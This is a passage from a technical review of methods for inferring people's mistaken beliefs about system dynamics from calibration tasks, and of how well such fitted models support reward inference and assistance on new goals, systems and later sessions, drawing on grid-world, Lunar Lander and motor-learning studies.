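The years must also differ enough. An and colleagues state this as a condition on a matrix of observed choice probabilities, and researchers can check the condition in their data. If the person has no final year to plan for, their choices in a given state never change, so watching for longer adds nothing new. In that case, An and colleagues require a second state variable that the person understands correctly, that affects payoffs in a simple way, and that takes at least two more values than the first. Researchers must also know all of the person's beliefs about one action.

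They applied the method to American women aged 39 to 60 who were deciding whether to work. With household income divided into three levels, they needed six years of data on each woman. They estimated that people with low incomes were too optimistic about the chance that their income would rise. In simulations, wrongly assuming that beliefs were accurate gave payoffs that were off by 22 to 40 per cent, and increasing the sample from 300 people to 2,500 did not help.

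### The grid world with one to 49 tasks

Reddy and colleagues varied the number of tasks from one to 49 and gave the observer 1,000 demonstrations of each task. They used the two simulated users described earlier, one with the same mix-up of the buttons everywhere and one whose mix-up depended on the square. They measured how often the fitted model predicted the square that the user expected to reach, averaging over ten random repetitions.

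The fitted models became more accurate as the number of tasks increased. Because every task had the same number of demonstrations, more tasks also meant more data, so the experiment does not show how much of the improvement came from the variety of tasks. Comparing 1,000 demonstrations of each of 49 tasks with 49,000 demonstrations of one task would have separated the effect of variety from the effect of more data.

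The observer did not need 64 tasks to get accurate models, probably because these users were certain where each button led. As in the one-step case, fewer tasks can be enough when the user is certain. A user who thought the buttons sometimes failed would have been a harder test.

The observer learned the mix-up much more easily when it was the same in every square. The number of unknowns does not explain this difference, because both versions of the model allowed a separate mix-up in each square, which gave both users the same number. There would have been only 12 unknowns if the observer had assumed a single mix-up. One possible reason for the difference is that the users went to different parts of the grid. Someone with a different mix-up in each square can get stuck moving back and forth between two squares, and the observer then learns little about the others.

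### Repetitions and states visited

Repeating a task makes the observer's estimates more precise. Suppose a person presses left 90 per cent of the time in some state, so the log-odds of left over right are 2.2. The typical error in the estimated log-odds is 0.33 after 100 choices in that state and 0.17 after 400. If reaching the goal is worth 5, these correspond to errors of 0.07 and 0.03 in the estimated difference between the probabilities of reaching the goal that the person assigns to left and right. But repeating the task cannot distinguish two beliefs that predict the same choices on it.

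The count also assumes that the observer sees the person act in every state. A direct route from one corner of the grid to the opposite corner takes 12 moves, so it shows choices in only 12 of the 49 squares. Each such task gives the observer 36 numbers instead of 147, so matching the 9,408 unknowns would take more than 260 tasks. The observer can easily cover more squares by starting each attempt from a different place. Mistakes also help, because they take people to squares they did not mean to visit.

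Some of the numbers are also hard to measure. If a person presses a button once in a thousand choices, the observer can tell that they think pressing it is bad, but not exactly how bad. Tasks on which several actions seem almost equally good give more precise comparisons.

### Choosing informative tasks

The best tasks are ones where rival beliefs predict different actions. Suppose a person has four arrow keys, and an observer considers it equally likely that the person believes the keys work as marked, that left and right are swapped, or that up and down are swapped. The person presses the key they believe is best 91 per cent of the time and each of the others 3 per cent of the time. When they believe two keys are equally good, they press each of those 47 per cent of the time.

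The observer can compare tasks by their expected information, which is how much one press reduces uncertainty on average. One bit is the information gained from answering a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

| Task | Expected information from the first press | After the person pressed right when told to go right |
|---|---|---|
| Go right | 0.68 bits | 0.07 bits |
| Go up | 0.68 bits | 0.75 bits |
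| Go up and right | 0.61 bits | 0.36 bits |

Going right is as good a first task as any, but once the person has pressed right, repeating the task would teach the observer almost nothing. The observer should ask them to go up instead, since the two beliefs that are still likely differ on which key does that.

This approach is called Bayesian optimal experimental design. *Designing optimal behavioral experiments using machine learning* describes it as a search for experiments that researchers expect to yield informative data. Rafferty's work on game design takes the same approach. The talk *Optimal game design for behavioral research and educational assessment* reports that the best games needed half as many players for the same precision.

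An informative task may need to last long enough for different beliefs to lead to different actions. In the earlier example of a point that keeps moving, a user who ignores inertia and one who understands it both begin by pressing toward the target. Their actions differ only after about the sixth press, when the user who understands inertia brakes. A target very close to the start would hardly distinguish them.

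### Choosing environments to learn a goal

*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut et al., 2026) studies the opposite problem. The observer knows the dynamics but not the person's reward, and chooses which environments to watch the person in.

Identifying a reward usually takes far fewer environments than identifying a dynamics model takes tasks. A reward that depends on the state and action has one unknown for each state-action pair, or 196 in the grid, and each environment supplies 147 numbers, so two environments could be enough. Rawat and Rust cite a proof by Cao and colleagues (2021) that two environments with sufficiently different dynamics identify the reward, except for a constant that doesn't affect behaviour. An unrestricted dynamics model in the same grid has 48 times as many unknowns as the reward.

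Villin and colleagues' method first goes through the environments in turn to get a rough estimate of the reward. It then repeatedly picks the environment expected to most reduce the remaining uncertainty about the reward. They tested it on simulated experts in sets of 100 random 49-square mazes. A version that skipped the first phase learned as much from 20 demonstrations as going through the mazes in turn did from 100. The full method, which spent a third of its demonstrations on the first phase, caught up with that version after about 60.

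The advantage of choosing environments over going through them in turn depended on how varied they were. When they all revealed the same things about the reward, choosing made no difference. When they varied unevenly, the method concentrated on a few typical environments and one very unusual one. Going through them in turn wastes demonstrations on redundant environments, as it would with calibration tasks that have almost identical goals.

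Villin and colleagues also studied how many demonstrations to collect each time they chose an environment. Up to a certain number, each extra demonstration improves their guarantee as much as choosing an environment again would. Beyond that number the guarantee stops improving, because repeated demonstrations in the same environment reduce noise but give no information about other parts of the reward.

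More surprisingly, the method often chose mazes in which walls blocked every goal. The expert then wandered at random, which showed that no reachable square was worth more than the others. A calibration task that a person cannot complete might be similarly useful, since pressing buttons at random may mean they think nothing they do will reach the goal. But a real person may also press buttons at random because they have given up.

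Villin and colleagues' proof requires the first phase because an observer with a poor early estimate may choose the wrong environments. Their experiments suggest that this phase can be short or even unnecessary, but their simulated experts chose exactly as the method assumed. With real people, it still seems sensible to begin with a few varied tasks, because an observer who picks only tasks that distinguish between beliefs already on a list is less likely to notice that the person's actual belief is missing.

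## Whether the fitted model holds beyond the calibration tasks

An observer fits a person's internal dynamics model in order to use it somewhere else. Often the person and the machine stay the same and only the goal is new. But an assistant may also use the model to alter the person's commands, and the observer may apply it to another person, to another machine, or to the same person at a later time. A model can survive one of these changes and fail under another, and researchers have tested them unevenly:

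| What changes | Most direct evidence | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| The goal | Simulated users in a grid (Reddy and colleagues) | Whether it works with people |
| An assistant alters the commands | 12 people playing Lunar Lander (Reddy and colleagues) | Whether it works at new landing sites |
| The person | The same 12 people, each assisted with a model of earlier players | Whether people differ in ways the study could not detect |
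| The system | A simulated traveller on a second map (Herman and colleagues) | Whether mistaken beliefs carry over, since this traveller had none |
| The time | A monkey whose cursor the experimenters altered | Whether a model lasts from one day to the next |

Assisting someone and inferring their goal also depend on different parts of the model. To assist, internal-to-real transfer needs only the result the person expects one step ahead. A goal may be many steps away, so an observer trying to infer it also has to know how the person plans. The Lunar Lander assistant's success is therefore weak evidence that the same model would identify a hidden landing site.

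As the previous section explained, two people can make the same choices while expecting different results from each button. An observer who mistakes one person's expectations for the other's can still infer their goals, but an assistant that tries to produce the result each person expected may help only one of them.

### A hidden goal on the same system

Reddy and colleagues tested reward learning on the simulated user who had mixed up the four buttons in the same way everywhere in a 49-square grid. The algorithm first learned the mix-up from tasks with known targets. It then inferred the rewards behind the user's behaviour on ten random tasks, with a separate reward for each square. Reddy and colleagues computed the best policy for the inferred rewards and measured how much true reward it collected.

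Inferring the user's rewards with the real dynamics failed. Suppose the user thinks a button moves them right when it really moves them up. To reach a square on the right, they press the button and move up instead. An observer who assumes the user understands the buttons concludes that they want something at the top. With the fitted model, the observer reads each press as an attempt to go right, and in the experiment this produced accurate reward estimates. Estimating rewards and beliefs together did much worse.

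The joint method was a variant of one by Herman and colleagues, who wanted to learn rewards in places where nobody knows the dynamics in advance. Their method looks for the reward, the person's beliefs and the real dynamics that maximise

Σ [log π(a | s) + log T_real(s′ | s, a)], with the sum over all recorded steps

The first term depends on the reward and the beliefs, and the second depends only on the real dynamics. In their experiment, Herman and colleagues assumed that the simulated traveller's beliefs were correct, so every recorded move showed what the traveller expected as well as what happened. When the user is mistaken, the recorded moves no longer reveal the beliefs, so both the beliefs and the reward must be inferred from the button presses. Calibration tasks are meant to remove this ambiguity.

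The test favoured the calibrated model in two ways. The simulated user chose actions the way the algorithm assumes, and the mix-up was the easier of the two that Reddy and colleagues studied. They don't say whether the ten test targets had already served as calibration targets. This hardly matters for a mix-up that is the same everywhere, but if it varied from square to square, a new target could lead the user through squares that calibration had barely covered.

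A reviewer of Reddy and colleagues' paper doubted that the situation the method is meant for would arise often. It requires someone who is willing to perform many set tasks, whose own goal is still unknown, and who badly misunderstands the system. That seems unlikely in a single session with a new gadget, but more plausible for someone who uses a prosthetic limb or a remotely operated robot every day and whose goals change from hour to hour.

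Calibration data can also be used without fitting a model of the person. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) describes a network, trained on behaviour with known rewards, that maps a person's trajectories directly to a reward function. One part of the network summarises the trajectories, and another uses the summary to assign a reward to any state. The method doesn't assume that people choose soft-optimally. But the network has no explicit dynamics to carry over to a new goal, so it presumably needs training goals that resemble the hidden one. It also doesn't give an assistant the next state the person expected.

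### Errors that calibration tasks cannot show

A fitted model can predict every calibration task perfectly and still lead to the wrong inference about a person's goal. In an invented example, a person controls a delivery cart with two buttons. They believe that "fast" takes the cart to the loading dock with probability 0.6 and to a ramp with probability 0.4, and that "slow" takes it to the dock with probability 0.4 and otherwise leaves it where it is. In every calibration task, the experimenter pays them only for reaching the dock, though the amount varies.

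The observer's fitted model has the right probabilities for the dock, but it wrongly represents the person as expecting "fast" to miss onto the grass instead of the ramp. The calibration tasks cannot reveal this error, because the ramp and the grass were both worth nothing in those tasks.

Now the person wants to reach either the ramp or the grass, with equal probability, and getting there is worth 5 to them. If they want the ramp, "fast" is worth 0.4 × 5 = 2 more to them than "slow", so they press "fast" 88 per cent of the time. If they want the grass, neither button helps, and they press "fast" half the time. If they press "fast" on five separate attempts, the correct probability that they want the ramp is 0.94, but under the observer's model 0.94 is the probability that they want the grass.

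The tasks test the person's beliefs only where those beliefs make a difference to value. For someone who looks one step ahead, an error in the fitted model is invisible on a calibration task with reward R if

Σ e(s′) × R(s′) = 0, with the sum over all next states s′

where e(s′) is the error in the fitted difference between two actions' chances of leading to s′. If the new reward is a weighted sum of the calibration rewards, plus a constant, an invisible error is also harmless. Otherwise it may matter. A few varied goals can therefore be better preparation for a hidden goal than many goals that all reward the same outcome.

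The hovering task that a reviewer requested for Lunar Lander would have tested the fitted model in this way. Players' braking too late when landing could be explained by a belief that the game runs slower than it does or that gravity is weaker than it is. But a slower game would weaken the engine as well as gravity. Suppose the engine is twice as strong as gravity, so a player must fire it half the time to hover. A player who thinks the game runs at half speed would still do that, while one who thinks gravity is half as strong, but understands the engine, would begin by firing it only a quarter of the time. Two models that fit the landings about equally well could therefore predict very different hovering.

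### From wrong beliefs to wrong rewards

Another reviewer asked what would happen if the user's beliefs differed only slightly from the real dynamics. A similar question applies to calibration, since the fitted model will nearly always differ slightly from the person's own.

Hong and colleagues first proved that, when actions can take any value in a range, as joystick positions can, an arbitrarily small error in the model of a person can lead to a large error in the inferred reward. For any assumed model and any finite record of actions, they can construct a hypothetical person who differs from the model by as little as they like in every state and for every reward, and who was most likely to take each of the recorded actions. This person's true reward is still far from the one the observer infers.

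In their example, someone picks a number between 0 and 1, and the reward parameter θ determines whether low or high numbers pay more. The observer sees the person pick 1 and infers a high θ. But θ could be close to 0 if the person greatly overvalues a tiny range of numbers around 1. The person would pick from that range so rarely that their overall behaviour would hardly differ from what the observer's model predicts, yet the model would be wrong about the one choice the observer saw.

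Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice because the person's quirks would have to coincide with the recorded actions, and they would probably not match a second record. The construction also depends on continuous actions. If the person has only a few buttons, making one press much more probable noticeably changes how often they press that button.

Their second result is more encouraging. If D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the person's action probabilities and the assumed ones, averaged over the states the person visits, then

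expected squared error in the inferred reward ≤ (2/c) × D

The observer picks the reward that makes the actions most probable under the assumed model. By strong log-concavity, any other reward lowers the log-probability of the actions by at least (c/2) times its squared distance from the chosen reward. The true reward can therefore be far from the chosen one only if it makes the actions much less probable under the assumed model, and on average this drop in log-probability is at most D.

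Log-concavity roughly requires that once an action becomes less attractive as a reward parameter rises, it never becomes attractive again. Hong and colleagues give a simple case where this fails, a nine-square grid in which going up from the centre is worth the larger of θ and 10 − θ. Up is the best move only when θ is below 4 or above 6. Someone who goes up might therefore have a very low θ or a very high one, and a slight change in the assumed model could move the best estimate from one to the other.

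The constant c can also be very small. For a one-step choice between two options whose values differ by θ, the curvature of the log-probability is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of choosing the better option. If p can be as high as 0.99, c is at most 0.01, and the squared error may be 200 times D. When people almost never make mistakes, their choices reveal little beyond which option they prefer, so it is hard to estimate how strongly they prefer it.

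### A bound of 80

Hong and colleagues obtained the bound described earlier, for errors in the assumed dynamics, by combining the last result with a limit on D:

D ≤ 2 |A| R_max Δ / (1 − γ)²

Δ is the largest total difference, for any one state and action, between the probabilities the person assigns to the next states and the probabilities the observer thinks the person assigns. For example, if the person thinks a button works 95 per cent of the time and the observer thinks the person's figure is 90 per cent, Δ is 0.05 for the button working plus 0.05 for it failing, or 0.1.

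With four actions, a maximum reward of 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, the bound is

2 × 4 × 1 × 0.1 / 0.01 = 80

This guarantees nothing. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, the long-run values of any two actions differ by at most 20, so every action has a probability of at least about e⁻²¹. D therefore cannot exceed about 21, however wrong the observer's model is. The bound on the squared error would be 80 multiplied again by 2/c.

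The bound is too large partly because the proof counts the change in value once for every action. The soft maximum of several Q-values cannot change by more than the largest change in any one of them, so the factor |A| is unnecessary. Without it the bound is 20, which is still nearly the largest possible value. To guarantee a D of 0.1 with the improved bound, the observer would need to know every probability to within about 0.025 percentage points, which is far more precise than any calibration study with people has achieved.

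The bound therefore can't tell an observer whether a particular fitted model is good enough.

### Simulated travellers and imitated players

In experiments, the errors were much smaller than the bounds allow. Hong and colleagues placed their simulated traveller in three 8-by-4 grids that differed in the location of the safe nearby square. The safe square was worth 1 and the far square 3. The observer knew everything except the far square's value, which it had to choose from 64 candidates between 1 and 4.

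With a discount factor of 0.98 and five actions, the bound on D is 15,000 for a traveller who thinks the chance of slipping is 20 per cent instead of 30. The squared error in the reward could never exceed 4. As the traveller's beliefs became less accurate, the error in the inferred reward grew less than proportionally to D.

In one of the grids, the reward error rose especially quickly as the traveller's beliefs got worse, but D also rose quickly, so it was a better guide to the reward error than the size of the false belief. An observer can estimate D by holding out a calibration task and checking how well the fitted model, given the task's known goal, predicts the person's actions. Shah and colleagues found that an observer who infers the reward and the planner together can predict actions well and still infer a useless reward. In a calibration task, the observer already knows the reward,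 so a wrong reward can't compensate for a wrong model.

Hong and colleagues found the same pattern in a version of Lunar Lander with continuous controls, where the hidden goal was the position of the landing pad. Some simulated pilots misjudged how strongly the thrusters pushed sideways. Others were only partly trained, to imitate people still learning the game. In both cases, smaller errors in the assumed model went with smaller errors in the inferred position.

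A network learned to imitate the play of 10 people, who tended not to allow enough for gravity. They often crashed before they had moved far enough sideways, especially when the landing pad was away from the middle. The observer's model followed this network with probability α and a near-optimal pilot otherwise, and inference improved as α rose.

This is weaker evidence about calibration than it may seem. When α is 1, the observer's model is exactly the policy that produced the data, so inference should be accurate apart from sampling error. Models between the two extremes are wrong in an unusually mild way, because they always give some probability to what the imitated player would really do. A fitted dynamics model with the wrong physics might give almost no probability to the player's actual actions. Because the data came from 10 people combined, the experiment also can't show whether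 a model of one person would have helped to infer that person's goals.

### Another system

Herman and colleagues tested whether a fitted model transfers to another place. In their task, a traveller crossed terrain taken from satellite images. A move succeeded with probability 0.8 on open ground and 0.3 in forest, so the traveller had to weigh short cuts through the forest against longer but more reliable routes. The algorithm learned the reward and the chances of success from demonstrations on one map, then predicted the traveller's behaviour on another. It did better than two methods that estimated the dynamics only from the recorded moves.

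The traveller's beliefs were correct on both maps, so the test did not involve carrying over a mistake, but it does suggest how an observer might do so. Herman and colleagues learned one set of probabilities for forest and another for open ground, and both kinds of terrain appeared on the second map. A belief about forests, thrusters or brakes can at least be stated for another system, whereas a table of beliefs about 49 particular squares does not apply to a new grid. This does not establish whether people actually carry such beliefs over.

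An observer might instead infer the person's reward on a familiar system and carry only the reward over. Skalse and Abate show that this is also risky, because even a perfect model of how the person behaves on the first system doesn't guarantee that the inferred reward leads to good behaviour on a system with different dynamics. As explained earlier, a slight error in the assumed dynamics removes the guarantee even on the first system. They prove that the distance between the inferred and true rewards then can't be guaranteed to be below 0.5, on a scale where 0 means that two rewards rank all policies identically and 1 is the maximum.

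Hong and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the data determine a single reward and by measuring the distance between rewards instead of the quality of the resulting behaviour. They explain that in some environments small differences between rewards cause large differences in performance, so performance cannot be bounded without knowing where the observer will use the reward.

Watching the person on several systems helps. Villin and colleagues prove that, with enough demonstrations across a set of systems, the observer infers a reward that leads to nearly optimal behaviour on all of them. For systems outside the set, the guarantee includes an error that more demonstrations cannot remove. The proof assumes the expert understands every system. If the expert acts suboptimally, the guarantee worsens in proportion to the reward they lose, which could be a lot for someone who badly misunderstands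 the controls. The observer could use the person's internal model of each system instead of the real dynamics, but would then need calibration tasks on every system.

### New directions of movement

Motor-learning experiments show directly how expectations learned in one task spread to others. Krakauer, Pine and colleagues (2000), in *Learning of Visuomotor Transformations for Vectorial Planning of Reaching Trajectories*, had people move a cursor to targets by sliding one hand across a tablet they could not see. The cursor moved 30 degrees anticlockwise of the hand's direction in some experiments, and 1.5 times as far as the hand in others. Each group of six practised with one or more targets, then reached for others without seeing the cursor.

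People who practised with the larger cursor movements at one target applied what they learned to every distance and direction. Those who practised with the rotated cursor in a single direction corrected 81 per cent of the rotation in that direction by the end of training, but the correction fell off steeply in other directions.

Practising in more directions helped people apply the correction in untrained ones. After practising in four directions, people applied about 84 per cent of the correction at 22.5 degrees from a trained direction. They applied all of it only after practising in eight. After practising in two directions 45 degrees apart, they applied about 83 per cent of it between the two.

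Suppose an observer fits a model to someone who has practised in one direction and now corrects for 24 degrees of the rotation. The observer assumes the person expects the same rotation in every direction. In some other direction the person corrects for only 6 degrees, so the observer misjudges the intended cursor direction by 18 degrees. With 16 evenly spaced targets, as in the monkey experiments, neighbouring targets are 22.5 degrees apart, so the observer picks the wrong one. The observer could let the rotation vary with direction, but would then need calibration targets in many directions.

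The rotation transferred much better to new distances and postures. People trained with a target 7.2 centimetres away corrected equally well at 2.4, 4.8 and 9.6 centimetres. In another experiment, people learned a 60-degree rotation and then moved to a position that changed their shoulder angle. They kept moving the hand in almost the same direction, although this required different joint movements. An observer therefore can't tell how far an expectation will transfer just by counting the changes. The same people might need recalibrating for a target in a new direction but not for a new posture.

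In *Visuomotor Learning Generalizes Around the Intended Movement*, Day, Roemmich and colleagues (2016) had participants say aloud where they were aiming. They found that learning spread around the direction in which participants aimed, not the direction in which their hand moved. An observer who knows only the target and the hand's path may therefore misjudge where the learning is strongest. Asking people where they are aiming adds little work to a calibration task.

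People in these experiments had acquired their expectations within the hour. A false belief that someone has held for years may generalize more widely, because they have had time to apply it to many situations.

### A later time

Time can matter even when nothing else changes. Krakauer and colleagues observed that people's corrections for a rotation faded early in learning, within the few seconds between one movement and the next. When the same people learned the rotation in several single directions, the researchers left several days between sessions to limit carry-over. A calibration model may therefore be slightly out of date almost immediately, while traces of earlier practice may last longer.

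Reddy and colleagues did not retest their Lunar Lander players later. The monkey's fitted model stayed nearly constant until the experimenters altered the cursor, so how long a person's model lasts probably depends more on whether it keeps causing failures than on how much time passes.

### Testing hidden goals person by person

The most informative experiment would hide some goals from the algorithm, infer them for each person separately, and compare the person's own fitted model with models fitted to other people. In Lunar Lander, each player could fly to six of the nine landing sites for calibration, and the experimenter could privately assign them one of the other three on each test flight. The hidden sites should include those at the edges, since a site between two calibration sites is an easier test. The experimenter should also ask players to hover on some test flights, so that the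 goal differs in more than location.

The algorithm would then give a probability to each possible goal under several models:

- the real dynamics, with allowance for slips and slow reactions
- the player's own fitted model
- a model fitted to all the other players
- a model fitted to one other player, from the same amount of data

The last comparison is needed because 11 players supply far more data than one, so a model of the whole group could beat a player's own model simply by being less noisy, even if players have different beliefs. If a player's own model beats those of individual strangers, it has captured something about that player. If all the fitted models do equally well and beat the real dynamics, the players probably share a mistake, and a designer can calibrate on a few people and apply the result to everyone. If the real dynamics do just as well once the algorithm allows for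 slow reactions, there is little reason to attribute false beliefs to the players.

Small advantages would show up over many flights. If a player's own model gives the true site a probability of 0.6 on average and a stranger's model gives it 0.5, each flight favours the player's own model by a factor of about 1.2, and 20 flights favour it by about 38 to 1. The experimenter would still need to find the same advantage in most players before concluding that individual calibration is worthwhile.

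Test flights should be mixed in with calibration flights so that practice affects both equally. Running a second round of test flights a week later and scoring it with the original models would show how soon each player needs calibrating again.
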